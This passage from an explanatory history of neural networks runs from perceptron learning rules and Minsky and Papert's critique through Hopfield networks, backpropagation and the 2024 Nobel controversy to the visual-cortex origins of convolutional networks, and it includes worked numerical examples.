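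A standard proof treats each list of inputs, including the constant 1 for the bias, as an arrow of length at most R. It assumes that an ideal arrow of weights, of length 1, gets every example right by a margin of at least γ, and that the actual weights start at zero with η = 1. Each correction increases the overlap (the dot product) between the actual and ideal weights by at least γ. It also increases the squared length of the actual weights by at most R², because the rule makes a correction only where the weighted sum was zero or had the wrong sign. After k corrections, the overlap is at least kγ and the length is at most R√k. The overlap cannot exceed the length, so k is at most R²/γ². For the "or" example this limit is 27, and the unit made only 4 corrections.

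The theorem does not guarantee that a solution exists, and the limit can be enormous if the margin is tiny. It also does not apply to examples outside the training set.

When a unit fires by mistake, Hebb's rule strengthens the connections that caused the mistake, while Rosenblatt's weakens them. Rosenblatt's rule changes each connection by ηtx − ηox. The first term is Hebb's rule with the correct answer, t, in place of the unit's own output, o, much like the forced responses of 1958. The second term subtracts the same product for the unit's own output, so the two terms cancel and learning stops once the answers are right. Unlike Hebb's postulate, the rule needs a teacher who knows the correct answer.

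Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his doctoral student Marcian Hoff published a similar rule a few months after Rosenblatt. Widrow told Olazaran that the two groups had worked independently. The Widrow-Hoff rule is

Δw = η(t − s)x

where s is the weighted sum before the threshold. This is gradient descent on the squared error, and it keeps adjusting the weights even when the final answer is right. With the weights in the last row of the table, the inputs (1,1) give a sum of 2 where the target is 1. Rosenblatt's rule does nothing, since the unit correctly fires, but the Widrow-Hoff rule lowers both weights and the bias. With a small learning rate, it settles near weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.25, which give sums of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25 for the four pairs. None of these is exactly 0 or 1, but a threshold of 0.5 separates them correctly. If no weights can classify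 every example correctly, the Widrow-Hoff rule still settles on a compromise, while Rosenblatt's keeps changing the weights forever.

Widrow and Hoff called their unit the adaline, for "adaptive linear neuron". When neural networks later became unpopular, Widrow's group changed the last word to "element". The mathematics stayed the same, and engineers used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines and interference in antennas.

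Random wiring was the most distinctive idea Rosenblatt had taken from his view of the brain, but it did not last. Widrow recalled telling him that it broke up the structure of an image, but said he could not convince him. A third group, led by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), replaced it with a set of optical masks that each picked out a feature of the image. Rosen said that they got the idea from recordings of cells in cats and frogs, including the work on the frog's eye by Lettvin and colleagues. If he remembered correctly, a design based on newer neuroscience had replaced one based on older neuroscience within about five years.

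### What one layer cannot do

No single threshold unit can compute "exclusive or", which means firing if exactly one of two inputs is on. With the unit from the "or" example, the four cases require:

- (0,0) gives 0, so b ≤ 0
- (1,0) gives 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- (0,1) gives 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- (1,1) gives 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These cannot both be true, so no such weights exist.

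One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It fires only if both inputs are on, and then inhibits the output strongly enough to keep it silent. Researchers knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" to show the limits of a single layer, and added that nobody had a general way to train the units in between.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, the MIT mathematicians Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked how much of the retina each of a perceptron's association units must see. If a unit has to see nearly everything, the network no longer works by combining small local observations, which was the point of the design. People often credit the book with discovering that a perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", but this isn't quite right, because one of Rosenblatt's association units could happen to be wired as the extra unit needed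 to compute it.

They proved that to tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, at least one association unit must be connected to every point on the retina. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, some units must be connected to more points as the retina grows. For a retina of 100 by 100 points, some would need connections to many hundreds.

A simple version of the second argument assumes that each association unit receives input from only a small circle of the retina. The figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both pieces join the same two bars, the third is left loose and the figure is in two parts. If they join different pairs, the figure is connected. No association unit receives input from both ends, so each end adds its own amount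 to the total, as the two inputs do in "exclusive or". The same four contradictory conditions follow.

These theorems are about networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no theorem for networks with more layers. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a machine to do these tasks. Block's better point was that Rosenblatt's group had always treated the single layer as a first step.

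### Did the book end the research?

According to Olazaran's history, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had moved on by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out. Widrow was working on antennas, and the SRI group was starting to build a robot controlled by ordinary computer programs. These dates don't fit well with the usual story that the book ended research on neural networks for more than a decade.

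Both groups gave the same technical reason. They knew they needed several layers of adjustable weights but could not find a way to train them. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Rosen called the problem "most critical". Rosenblatt had listed it among the unsolved problems in 1962, along with distinguishing a figure from its background, which he thought was even harder.

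Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility despite the book's late date, because Minsky had been making many of the same arguments at conferences since the late 1950s. The two began their project around 1963, and both later said they wanted to stop money from going to ever larger perceptrons. Minsky also advised the SRI group, which hired one of his former students to teach it the programming language LISP.

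The competition for that money was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols such as words and logical statements. From 1964, the US Department of Defense supplied about three quarters of American AI funding for ten years, mainly through its research agency ARPA, and concentrated it on a few symbolic AI centres. These centres also had the best computers, while the SRI group had no computer for simulations until 1964. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of perhaps $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared, but doubted that more money would have made much difference. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak when he died in a sailing accident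 in 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

Olazaran concludes that nothing in the theorems required anyone to abandon neural networks, which is right, since the theorems did not cover networks with several trained layers. He also concludes that the controversy ended because one side gathered more powerful allies, which is harder to accept as a full explanation. He assumes from the start, as a principle of his kind of sociology, that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a scientific dispute. Yet the people he interviewed described a technical failure that persuasion had not caused. The groups got stuck because they lacked a training method, and the funding and the rise of symbolic AI help explain why so few people kept looking for one.

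Both sides later told the story in ways that suited them. In 1976 the symbolic AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon counted the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own approach. In 1981, when neural networks still seemed to have failed, Minsky told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official version of the debate resulted from symbolic AI's rise and acceptance as the legitimate approach, and that researchers rewrote it after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Supporters of the revival could then present themselves as the few who had kept believing in a good idea.

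Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, mocked that version by retelling it as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen sent to kill her. He admitted to "some hostility" and to the worry about funding. But he said that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do, and that AI researchers had wrongly taken it as proof that all neural networks were bad. The theorems don't prove that, though the word "sterile" had invited that reading.

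Papert also rejected the idea that neural networks had revived because computers had become powerful enough. He wrote that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s were so small that researchers could easily have run them in 1970. In one of them, a network learned "exclusive or" after 2,232 rounds of training. He credited the revival to changes in intellectual fashion and gave little weight to the new training methods. But if he was right about the computers, the methods matter more, because they were among the few things researchers in 1970 lacked. Papert predicted that such networks would scale very badly, and today's far larger networks have proved him wrong. He also thought the new models used biological metaphors but did not depend on technical findings in biology.

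## Did the learning methods of the 1980s come from the brain?

Papert was largely right that the new neural networks of the 1980s did not depend on new findings in biology. Brain science provided the general picture of simple cells joined by adjustable connections, and Hebb's idea of how to store a memory. Physics provided a way to prove that such a network settles into a stable state. The calculation that now trains almost every neural network came from control theory and numerical computing, and engineers first used it to plan flight paths.

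### Hopfield's memory

John Hopfield was a physicist who had worked on crystals and then on the chemistry of cells. In a 2014 essay, excerpted by Laussy in *Hopfield14a*, he called his move to the nervous system "entirely accidental". The head of the Neuroscience Research Program wanted a physicist in the group, and a colleague had suggested Hopfield. Hopfield credited his first paper on neurons to the computers at Caltech, "a little neurobiology" and his knowledge of spin glasses. Spin glasses are magnetic materials in which some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others tend to oppose each other. No arrangement satisfies every pair, so a spin glass has many different stable states.

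Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether a large group of simple neurons could have abilities that no one had designed into its circuits. He hoped that memory might be as insensitive to detail as sound waves, which travel through any material whose particles collide, whatever the exact forces between them. This memory would retrieve a whole item from a part of it, such as a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)".

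In Hopfield's network, every unit connects to every other, and the weight from unit i to unit j equals the weight from j to i. Hopfield gave his units the values 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is simpler with 1 and −1, a version that he noted could store twice as much. The units update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its weighted inputs and becomes 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The energy of the whole network is

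E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where s is the state of a unit and the sum counts each pair once. If unit i changes by Δsᵢ while its weighted input is hᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢhᵢ. The update rule only ever moves a unit towards the sign of its input, so every change lowers the energy. The network has a limited number of states and can't go downhill forever, so it must stop.

This proof depends on the equal weights. If unit 1 copied unit 2 while unit 2 did the opposite of unit 1, the two would keep switching states indefinitely.

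A network can store a pattern by setting the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values in that pattern, so the weight is positive if the units agree and negative if they disagree. To store several patterns, it adds up the products for each pair. This extends Hebb's rule to cover disagreement.

A four-unit network that stores the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has weights of 1 between units 1 and 3 and between units 2 and 4, and the other four weights are −1. In the stored pattern, each of the six pairs contributes 1 to the sum, so the energy is −6. Flipping the first unit gives (−1, −1, 1, −1). The three pairs that include unit 1 now contribute −1 each and the other three still contribute 1, so the energy is 0. When unit 1 updates, its input is (−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3, so it switches back to 1 and the energy falls to −6. The other units would not change if they updated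 first, so the network always repairs this error.

With two units flipped, the outcome depends on chance. From (−1, 1, 1, −1), the network returns to the stored pattern if unit 1 or 2 updates first. If unit 3 or 4 does, it ends in the mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1), which was never stored but also has an energy of −6.

Stored patterns also interfere with one another. Hopfield found that a network can hold about 0.15 patterns per unit before recall becomes poor. In simulations, a network of 100 units recalled five patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. Adding more made every pattern irretrievable. But when he limited each weight to whole numbers between −3 and 3, the network lost its oldest patterns and kept the recent ones.

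The storage rule came from memory research. Hopfield cited the associative memories of Leon Cooper, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Teuvo Kohonen and others, which used the same kind of weights but had linear units. Given a cue made of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another, such a memory returned the same mixture of the two answers. Hopfield's network, with its threshold units, usually settles on one answer. Physical scientists had contributed even to this memory research. Cooper had won a Nobel Prize for the theory of superconductivity, and Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist.

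The energy in Hopfield's network came from the physics of magnets, as did the knowledge that such a system can have many stable states. The Nobel Committee for Physics, in its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), pointed out that Hopfield's two main equations are the ones physicists use for magnetic materials. A unit's weighted input corresponds to the magnetic field that an atom's neighbours exert on it.

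Hopfield tried to account for the biology. He argued that the brain has no clock to keep its neurons in step, so his units update at random times, unlike those of McCulloch and Pitts. He also knew that real neurons aren't connected equally in both directions. When he removed one of the two connections between each pair of units, the network made more errors but still settled into stable states. In Physics Today (1994), he added that a biological memory needs a biologically plausible way to insert new items, and Hebb's rule gave him one. His tests support his hope that the details matter little, but only for networks of up to 100 units storing random patterns.

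### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network stores the patterns it receives but doesn't discover what they have in common. Between 1983 and 1985, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski extended it into a network that could. They called it the Boltzmann machine, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Hinton had studied experimental psychology and then AI, and Sejnowski had been a doctoral student of Hopfield's.

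They added hidden units, which don't correspond to any part of the data and are free to represent regularities in it. They also made the updates random, so that the network sometimes moves to a state of higher energy. If the network runs long enough, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T acts as temperature. At T = 2, the stored pattern in the example above is about 20 times (e³) as probable as the damaged one.

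The learning rule compares two conditions:

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩free)

The angle brackets stand for averages. The first average is taken while the visible units are fixed to training examples, and the second while the network runs freely. The first term is Hebb's rule. The second term weakens the patterns the network produces by itself, and learning stops when the two averages match. Each weight change depends only on the two units that the weight connects, as one would want in a model of a synapse.

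In an interview quoted in Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation*, Hinton recalled thinking "That must be how the brain works", but simulations changed his mind. The rule subtracts one noisy estimate from another, and the noise made learning extremely slow.

### Deriving backpropagation

Backpropagation works for layered networks in which signals run only forwards. Consider a network with inputs xᵢ, one layer of hidden units and a single output y:

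aⱼ = Σ vⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ

hⱼ = f(aⱼ)

y = Σ wⱼhⱼ + c

The v's are the weights into the hidden units, the w's are the weights from them to the output, and b and c are biases. If the correct answer is t, the error is L = ½(y − t)². The aim is to find the slope of L with respect to each weight.

1. The slope for the output itself is δ = y − t.
2. Raising wⱼ slightly changes y in proportion to hⱼ, so the slope for wⱼ is δhⱼ. This is the Widrow-Hoff rule.
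3. Hidden unit j affects the error only through the output. A small change in aⱼ changes hⱼ by f′(aⱼ) times as much, where f′ is the slope of f, and that changes y by wⱼ times as much again. The slope for aⱼ is therefore δⱼ = δwⱼf′(aⱼ).
4. Raising vⱼᵢ changes aⱼ in proportion to xᵢ, so the slope for vⱼᵢ is δⱼxᵢ.

With several outputs, the hidden unit adds up δw over all of them before multiplying by f′. With more layers, step 3 repeats, one layer further back each time. The whole method follows from the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz knew in 1676.

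For example, let the inputs be 1 and 2, and let f be the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), whose slope is h(1 − h). Hidden unit A has weights 0.4 and −0.2, hidden unit B has −0.6 and 0.3, and all biases are 0. Both totals are 0, so both units give 0.5. With output weights of 0.8 and −0.4, the output is 0.2. If the correct output is 1, then δ is −0.8. For A, δⱼ is −0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.16, and for B it is −0.8 × −0.4 × 0.25 = 0.08, so raising A's total would reduce the error and raising B's would increase it. The slopes are −0.16 and −0.32 for A's weights, and 0.08 and 0.16 for B's. Moving every weight and bias against its slope with a step size of 0.1 raises the output from 0.2 to about 0.34.

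The great advantage of backpropagation is that it needs relatively little computation. It finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight in a single backward pass. Nudging each weight in turn and measuring the change in error would take a separate run for every weight, and NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to pronounce written English, had 18,629 weights.

Backpropagation needs a function f with a useful slope. The threshold units of McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt have none, since their output is flat everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps. Rosenblatt had described a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962, but he had to use rules of thumb to guess the errors of his hidden units. Widrow later said that backpropagation could not have worked with his group's units because they also lacked a useful slope.

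Liu suspects that the idea of the neuron as an all-or-none device misled these pioneers, though he ranks it behind bad luck as an explanation. That idea can't fully explain what happened, because Rosenblatt also discussed units with continuous outputs in his 1962 book, and Widrow said he was doing engineering, not modelling nature. But in at least one case, described below, the all-or-none neuron helped turn someone away from the method.

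### Where backpropagation came from

Around 1960, the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson studied how to steer aircraft and rockets efficiently. A vehicle's state at each moment depends on its state a moment earlier and on the controls. To improve a flight path, they worked backwards from the end, calculating how much a small change at each moment would alter the final result. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network can be written as a control problem of this kind, with layers in place of moments in time and weights in place of controls.

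Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up over a long computer calculation, and the work did not involve neurons. The thesis was in Finnish, and by Liu's count almost nobody cited it before the 2010s.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did start from ideas about the mind. He had tried Hebb's rule and decided it could only measure correlations, which would not be enough when many variables interacted. He then turned to Freud. In Werbos's paraphrase, if A causes B, an association grows from A to B. If B has an emotional charge, some of that charge flows back to A, in proportion to the charge on B and the strength of the association. Werbos wrote that this is "exactly what backpropagation does".

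Freud's rule, as Werbos put it, is nearly what backpropagation does. It gives A a charge of δw, which is step 3 without the slope f′. That is correct for linear units, but a network of linear units gains nothing from extra layers. Freud could have suggested sending a signal backwards through the same connections, but the rest had to come from calculus. The quoted accounts date from 1993 and later, although Werbos said that a paper he published in 1968 already discussed turning Freud's ideas into mathematics. The National Space Society's *Paul Werbos Biography* tells the same story and adds that he wanted a local, biologically plausible method.

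Werbos also argued from physiology. By his account, he showed Minsky recordings of neurons firing in volleys of varying strength, and argued that a smooth function described such a volley better than a 0 or a 1. Minsky answered that everybody knew a neuron was "a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it. Older neuroscience thus hindered the acceptance of a method that newer neuroscience supported.

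Werbos recalled that his Harvard committee first doubted the idea would work and later found it too simple for a thesis. One of the doubters was the control theorist Larry Ho. Some people have since credited Ho and Bryson with inventing backpropagation. If Werbos remembered this correctly, even an expert in the older method didn't see at once that it applied to neural networks. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the calculation in a model of nationalism, and published its use for neural networks in 1982.

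David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered the method in 1982 and later said he hadn't known of Werbos's work. He wanted to extend the Widrow-Hoff rule to several layers and began by pretending that the units were linear. When he described the method to Hinton, Hinton explained why it would fail, partly because it might get stuck at settings that were good but not the best. Hinton returned to it only after more than a year of trouble with Boltzmann machines. He asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, but they refused because neurons in the brain send bits, not real numbers, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

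Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made back-propagation famous with their 1986 paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. They wrote of "neurone-like units", but conceded at the end that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains. None of their four references was to a study of the brain. Two were to the books on perceptrons by Rosenblatt and by Minsky and Papert, one was to a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun, and one was to their own longer account.

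### What the psychologists added

Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to the parallel distributed processing group, named after the two-volume book it published in 1986. Its other leader was the psychologist James McClelland. The group began with six months of meetings in San Diego, where its members read everything they could find on neural networks. They wanted to explain human thought, and much of what they took from psychology was things to explain. For instance, children learning English often say "goed" after they have already used "went". Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that made similar mistakes without containing any explicit rule for the past tense.

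Researchers in the 1980s took general facts from neuroscience. Neurons need several milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise a word or a face in about half a second. That leaves time for perhaps a hundred steps in a row, so the brain must do many things at once. Brain damage usually makes performance worse by degrees and seldom erases a single memory. Hopfield told Physics Today for *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) that experiments on higher animals had shown that brain activity was spread over many neurons.

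These facts fit what the group called distributed representation. In a local representation, one unit stands for one thing, so eight people need eight units. In a distributed representation, a pattern across many units stands for each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three on/off units can stand for eight people. More usefully, similar people can have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one carries over to others.

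Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986 that backpropagation could find such patterns without being given them. They trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. Given a person and a relationship such as "father", the network had to name the relative. Each person was represented by a single active input unit, which carried no information about the person and fed into a layer of six units. After training, one of the six distinguished English people from Italian ones, and others responded to a person's generation or branch of the family. The network trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the other four right.

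Large language models do the same on a much larger scale. They convert each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until words used in similar ways have similar vectors. This method descends from Hinton's work on distributed representation, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues cited when they introduced a neural language model with learned word vectors in 2003. The link to neuroscience is weaker. Recordings had shown that brain activity was widespread, but not how a brain encodes a person or a word, and the useful patterns came from gradient descent.

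### The 2024 Nobel Prize

In October 2024, Hopfield and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Nobel Committee for Physics credited Hopfield with the 1982 memory and a 1984 version whose units take continuous values. It credited Hinton with the Boltzmann machine and a simplified form that he used in the 2000s to prepare networks of many layers for training. The committee also praised the 1986 work on backpropagation, but wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had "reinvented" the method, citing Linnainmaa and Werbos.

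Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who has long campaigned over credit in the field, called the award a prize for plagiarism, though he allowed that some of the plagiarism may have been unintentional. He made his case in a reply to Bradford (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*, an announcement of a discussion about the award. His main charge is that the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari published essentially the same memory network as Hopfield's in 1972. Amari's network stored patterns as correlations in its weights and recalled them from similar patterns. Hopfield cited two later papers by Amari but not that one.

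Schmidhuber seems right about priority. The Lamarr Institute's *Thoughts about the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* also credits Amari and the physicist William Little with conceiving such networks in the 1970s. The committee listed Amari's paper in its references but didn't mention him in the text. The charge of plagiarism is much harder to support. Schmidhuber says that the Amari papers Hopfield did cite were about a separate topic. But one of them is called "Neural theory of association and concept-formation", and Hopfield listed it among earlier work on his own question. Schmidhuber also accepts that Hopfield added the analysis of storage capacity and the energy argument for units that update one at a time. Those additions brought many physicists into the field.

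He makes a similar complaint about Hinton. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Ukraine, had trained networks with several layers by 1965, one layer at a time, and Amari trained hidden units by gradient descent in 1967. If so, the American groups that gave up in the 1960s for lack of a training method had missed work already published abroad. Stephen Grossberg, who had been building mathematical models of the brain since the 1950s, objected to both awards in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, and listed Amari and Werbos among those who had backpropagation before Hinton. Werbos says Grossberg told him in the 1970s that his idea was either already known or wrong.

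Hinton himself doesn't claim to have invented backpropagation, as Analytics India Magazine reported in *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation*.

Schmidhuber's objection to the physics is stronger than his objection to the people. He argues that modern AI runs on backpropagation and that Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines are irrelevant to it. The committee partly conceded this, writing that other methods later replaced Hinton's way of preparing deep networks. According to Physics Today, faster chips made Hinton's method unnecessary within a few years. But Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told the magazine that excitement about the method drew new students into the field, and he thought deep learning would not have developed in the same way without it.

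## How did recordings from the visual cortex lead to convolutional networks?

Backpropagation owed little to the brain, but one of the first networks trained with it for practical work had a layout that came from experiments on cats. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel suggested the layout in 1962, and the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built it into a network in 1980. His design also used the same weights at every position in an image. Sharing weights made later networks much easier to train, but it has no known counterpart in the cortex.

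### Hubel and Wiesel's cats

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex in 1958, they used small round spots, which work well on cells in the retina, but the cortical cells didn't respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had been recording from one cell for several hours when they slid a black dot into their instrument and "the cell went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the glass slide's edge, which swept across the retina at the right angle, rather than to the dot.

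In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) used a fine tungsten wire to record the spikes of single cells in 24 anaesthetised cats. They paralysed the eye muscles with a drug so that the image stayed still. They then shone spots and slits of light on the retina for about a second at a time, and mapped where light raised a cell's firing and where it lowered it. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each.

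One cell responded weakly to a small spot in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to a large disc covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit made it fire strongly, while a horizontal slit of the same size produced no response. A map of the receptive field showed that light excited the cell in a narrow upright strip and inhibited it on both sides. The vertical slit filled the strip and avoided the sides, while the horizontal slit covered little of the strip and more of the sides. The disc covered both the strip and the sides, so excitation and inhibition cancelled. An artificial unit with positive weights in the strip and negative weights beside it would respond the same way.

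Some cells did not fit this description. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, extended the work to 303 cells in 40 cats. They called 233 of them simple, because a map of each cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions predicted its response to other shapes, and the other 70 complex. A complex cell also preferred a line or edge at one angle, but the line could lie anywhere within a fairly large area, and maps made with small spots did not predict this. However, Hubel and Wiesel studied half of the simple cells mainly with moving lines, and acknowledged that some of those might have turned out to be complex.

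They explained both types with a hierarchy. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through a relay called the lateral geniculate body, whose cells respond best to round spots. If several of these cells have receptive fields along a straight line and all excite one cortical cell, that cell will respond best to a line in that position, as a simple cell does. If several simple cells prefer the same angle in slightly different positions and all excite another cell, that cell will respond to a line at that angle in any of those positions, as a complex cell does.

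A simple cell responds only when many of its inputs are active together, which makes it more selective than they are, while a complex cell responds when any few of its inputs are active, which makes it less selective than they are. Hubel and Wiesel speculated that still higher-order cells could combine complex cells and respond to a whole shape wherever it appeared. The brain would then not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

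Hubel and Wiesel inferred this wiring from the cells' responses and had not seen any of the connections. They called their diagrams tentative and warned against taking them literally. Their best supporting evidence was that cells preferring the same angle lay together in columns running through the thickness of the cortex, so the cells connected in their scheme were neighbours.

### The neocognitron

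In 1975 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network called the cognitron. It learned to recognise patterns without labels but treated the same pattern in a new place as a different one. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) solved this problem using Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy.

Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel's papers and drew a diagram matching each layer of his network to a type of cell, so the borrowing is clearly documented. He also knew that their hierarchy was not quite right, because physiologists had found connections that ran directly from the lateral geniculate body to complex cells, skipping the simple ones. He kept the scheme as a description of the main flow of information and extended it further than Hubel and Wiesel had, encouraged by reports of cells in the monkey's temporal lobe that responded to shapes as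 specific as the silhouette of a monkey's hand.

The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells, modelled on simple cells, detect a particular feature in a particular place. C-cells, modelled on complex cells, each receive signals from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature in neighbouring places, and respond if at least one of them is strongly active. The network had three such pairs of layers after an input of 16 by 16 points. To recognise the letter A, S-cells in the first pair might detect its pointed top and the joints of its crossbar. S-cells in the second pair would respond if these features were in roughly the right arrangement. By the last layer, a single C-cell covered the entire image.

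Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes. All the cells in a plane had identical input connections, except that each looked at a different part of the image. The network learned in four steps:

1. Fukushima showed it a pattern, without saying what the pattern was.
2. Among the S-cells looking at roughly the same place, the one with the largest output became a candidate.
3. If a plane had several candidates, only the strongest counted, and its connections from active inputs grew stronger, in proportion to the input.
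4. Every other cell in that plane received the same changes.

Step 3 is close to Hebb's rule, with a competition added so that different planes learn different features. Fukushima started each plane with a weak preference for lines at a different angle.

Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing it one drawing of each 20 times in random positions. Afterwards each digit activated its own C-cell in the last layer and no other. The response did not change when the digit moved, and it persisted despite modest changes in shape and size and some noise. The network also learned to tell apart X, Y, T and Z, which share many parts. With all ten digits, it succeeded only if he carefully adjusted the settings and the way he presented the patterns. He blamed the small number of planes, which he could not increase because his computer had too little memory. His tests showed that the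 design could work, but they did not measure how often the network would misread handwriting from people whose writing it had not been trained on.

### LeCun's digits

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) at Bell Laboratories did measure this in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, using digits from handwritten zip codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Their network alternated the same two kinds of layer as Fukushima's, but they trained all of its weights by backpropagation, with the correct answers supplied.

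The S-cell layers became convolutions. A convolution moves one small set of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position:

y(r, c) = Σ w(i, j) x(r + i, c + j) + b

Here r and c are the row and column of the filter's top left corner, and the sum covers every weight in the filter. The outputs form a new image, called a feature map, that shows where the feature occurs.

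Suppose a 5-by-5-pixel image has a patch of light (1) at the upper right and is dark (0) elsewhere. The filter is 2 by 2, with weights of −1 in its left column, weights of 1 in its right column and no bias. At each position, it adds the two pixel values on the right and subtracts the two on the left.

| Row | Image | Feature map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 0 0 |
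| 3 | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 | |

In the top left corner, all four pixels are dark and the output is 0. One step to the right, the filter lies across the edge of the patch and gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. Inside the patch it gives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The map therefore marks vertical edges with light on the right. Uniform light or a horizontal edge across the whole image would give 0 everywhere, much as Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells ignored diffuse light and lines at the wrong angle.

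The C-cell layers became pooling, which shrinks the map. Keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block of outputs leaves 2 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Le Cun and colleagues took the average of each block instead, which would give 1 and 0 in the top row and 0.25 and 0 in the bottom row. If the edge of the patch moves one pixel to the left, the numbers in the map move from the second column to the first, and the pooled result stays the same. But if it moves one pixel to the right, the numbers cross into the next block and the pooled result changes. One pooling step tolerates only some small shifts, so the network repeats the process.

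The first layer of the Bell Laboratories network had four feature maps of 24 by 24 units, made by moving 5 by 5 filters over a 28 by 28 input. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable parameters. The group reached this size by deleting the parameters that mattered least, a technique they called Optimal Brain Damage.

After 30 passes through 9,840 training digits, the network misread 1.1% of them. On 2,707 new digits it misread 3.4%. Some of the new digits were printed, but all the errors were on handwritten ones, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%. About half of the errors came from the earlier step that cut the zip codes into separate digits, and another quarter came from wrong labels. To get the error on handwriting down to 1%, the network had to reject 9% of the digits. That figure is slightly optimistic, because the group used the test digits to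 choose when the network should reject a digit.

### The part the cortex lacks

A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights and a bias, so each feature map of 576 units needs 26 parameters. If every unit instead had its own connection to every point of the 28 by 28 input, the map would need 784 × 576 = 451,584 weights, plus the biases.

Two ideas produce this saving. The first is to connect each unit to only 25 points, with its own weights, which reduces the number of parameters to 576 × 26 = 14,976, about 30 times fewer. This has a clear biological counterpart, since cells in the visual cortex respond to small parts of the scene. The second is to make all 576 units use the same weights, which reduces the number by another factor of 576.

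An earlier experiment suggests that weight sharing also contributed more to accuracy. LeCun's *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989) compared several networks on small digits drawn with a mouse, using 320 images for training and 160 for testing.

| Network | Adjustable parameters | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|
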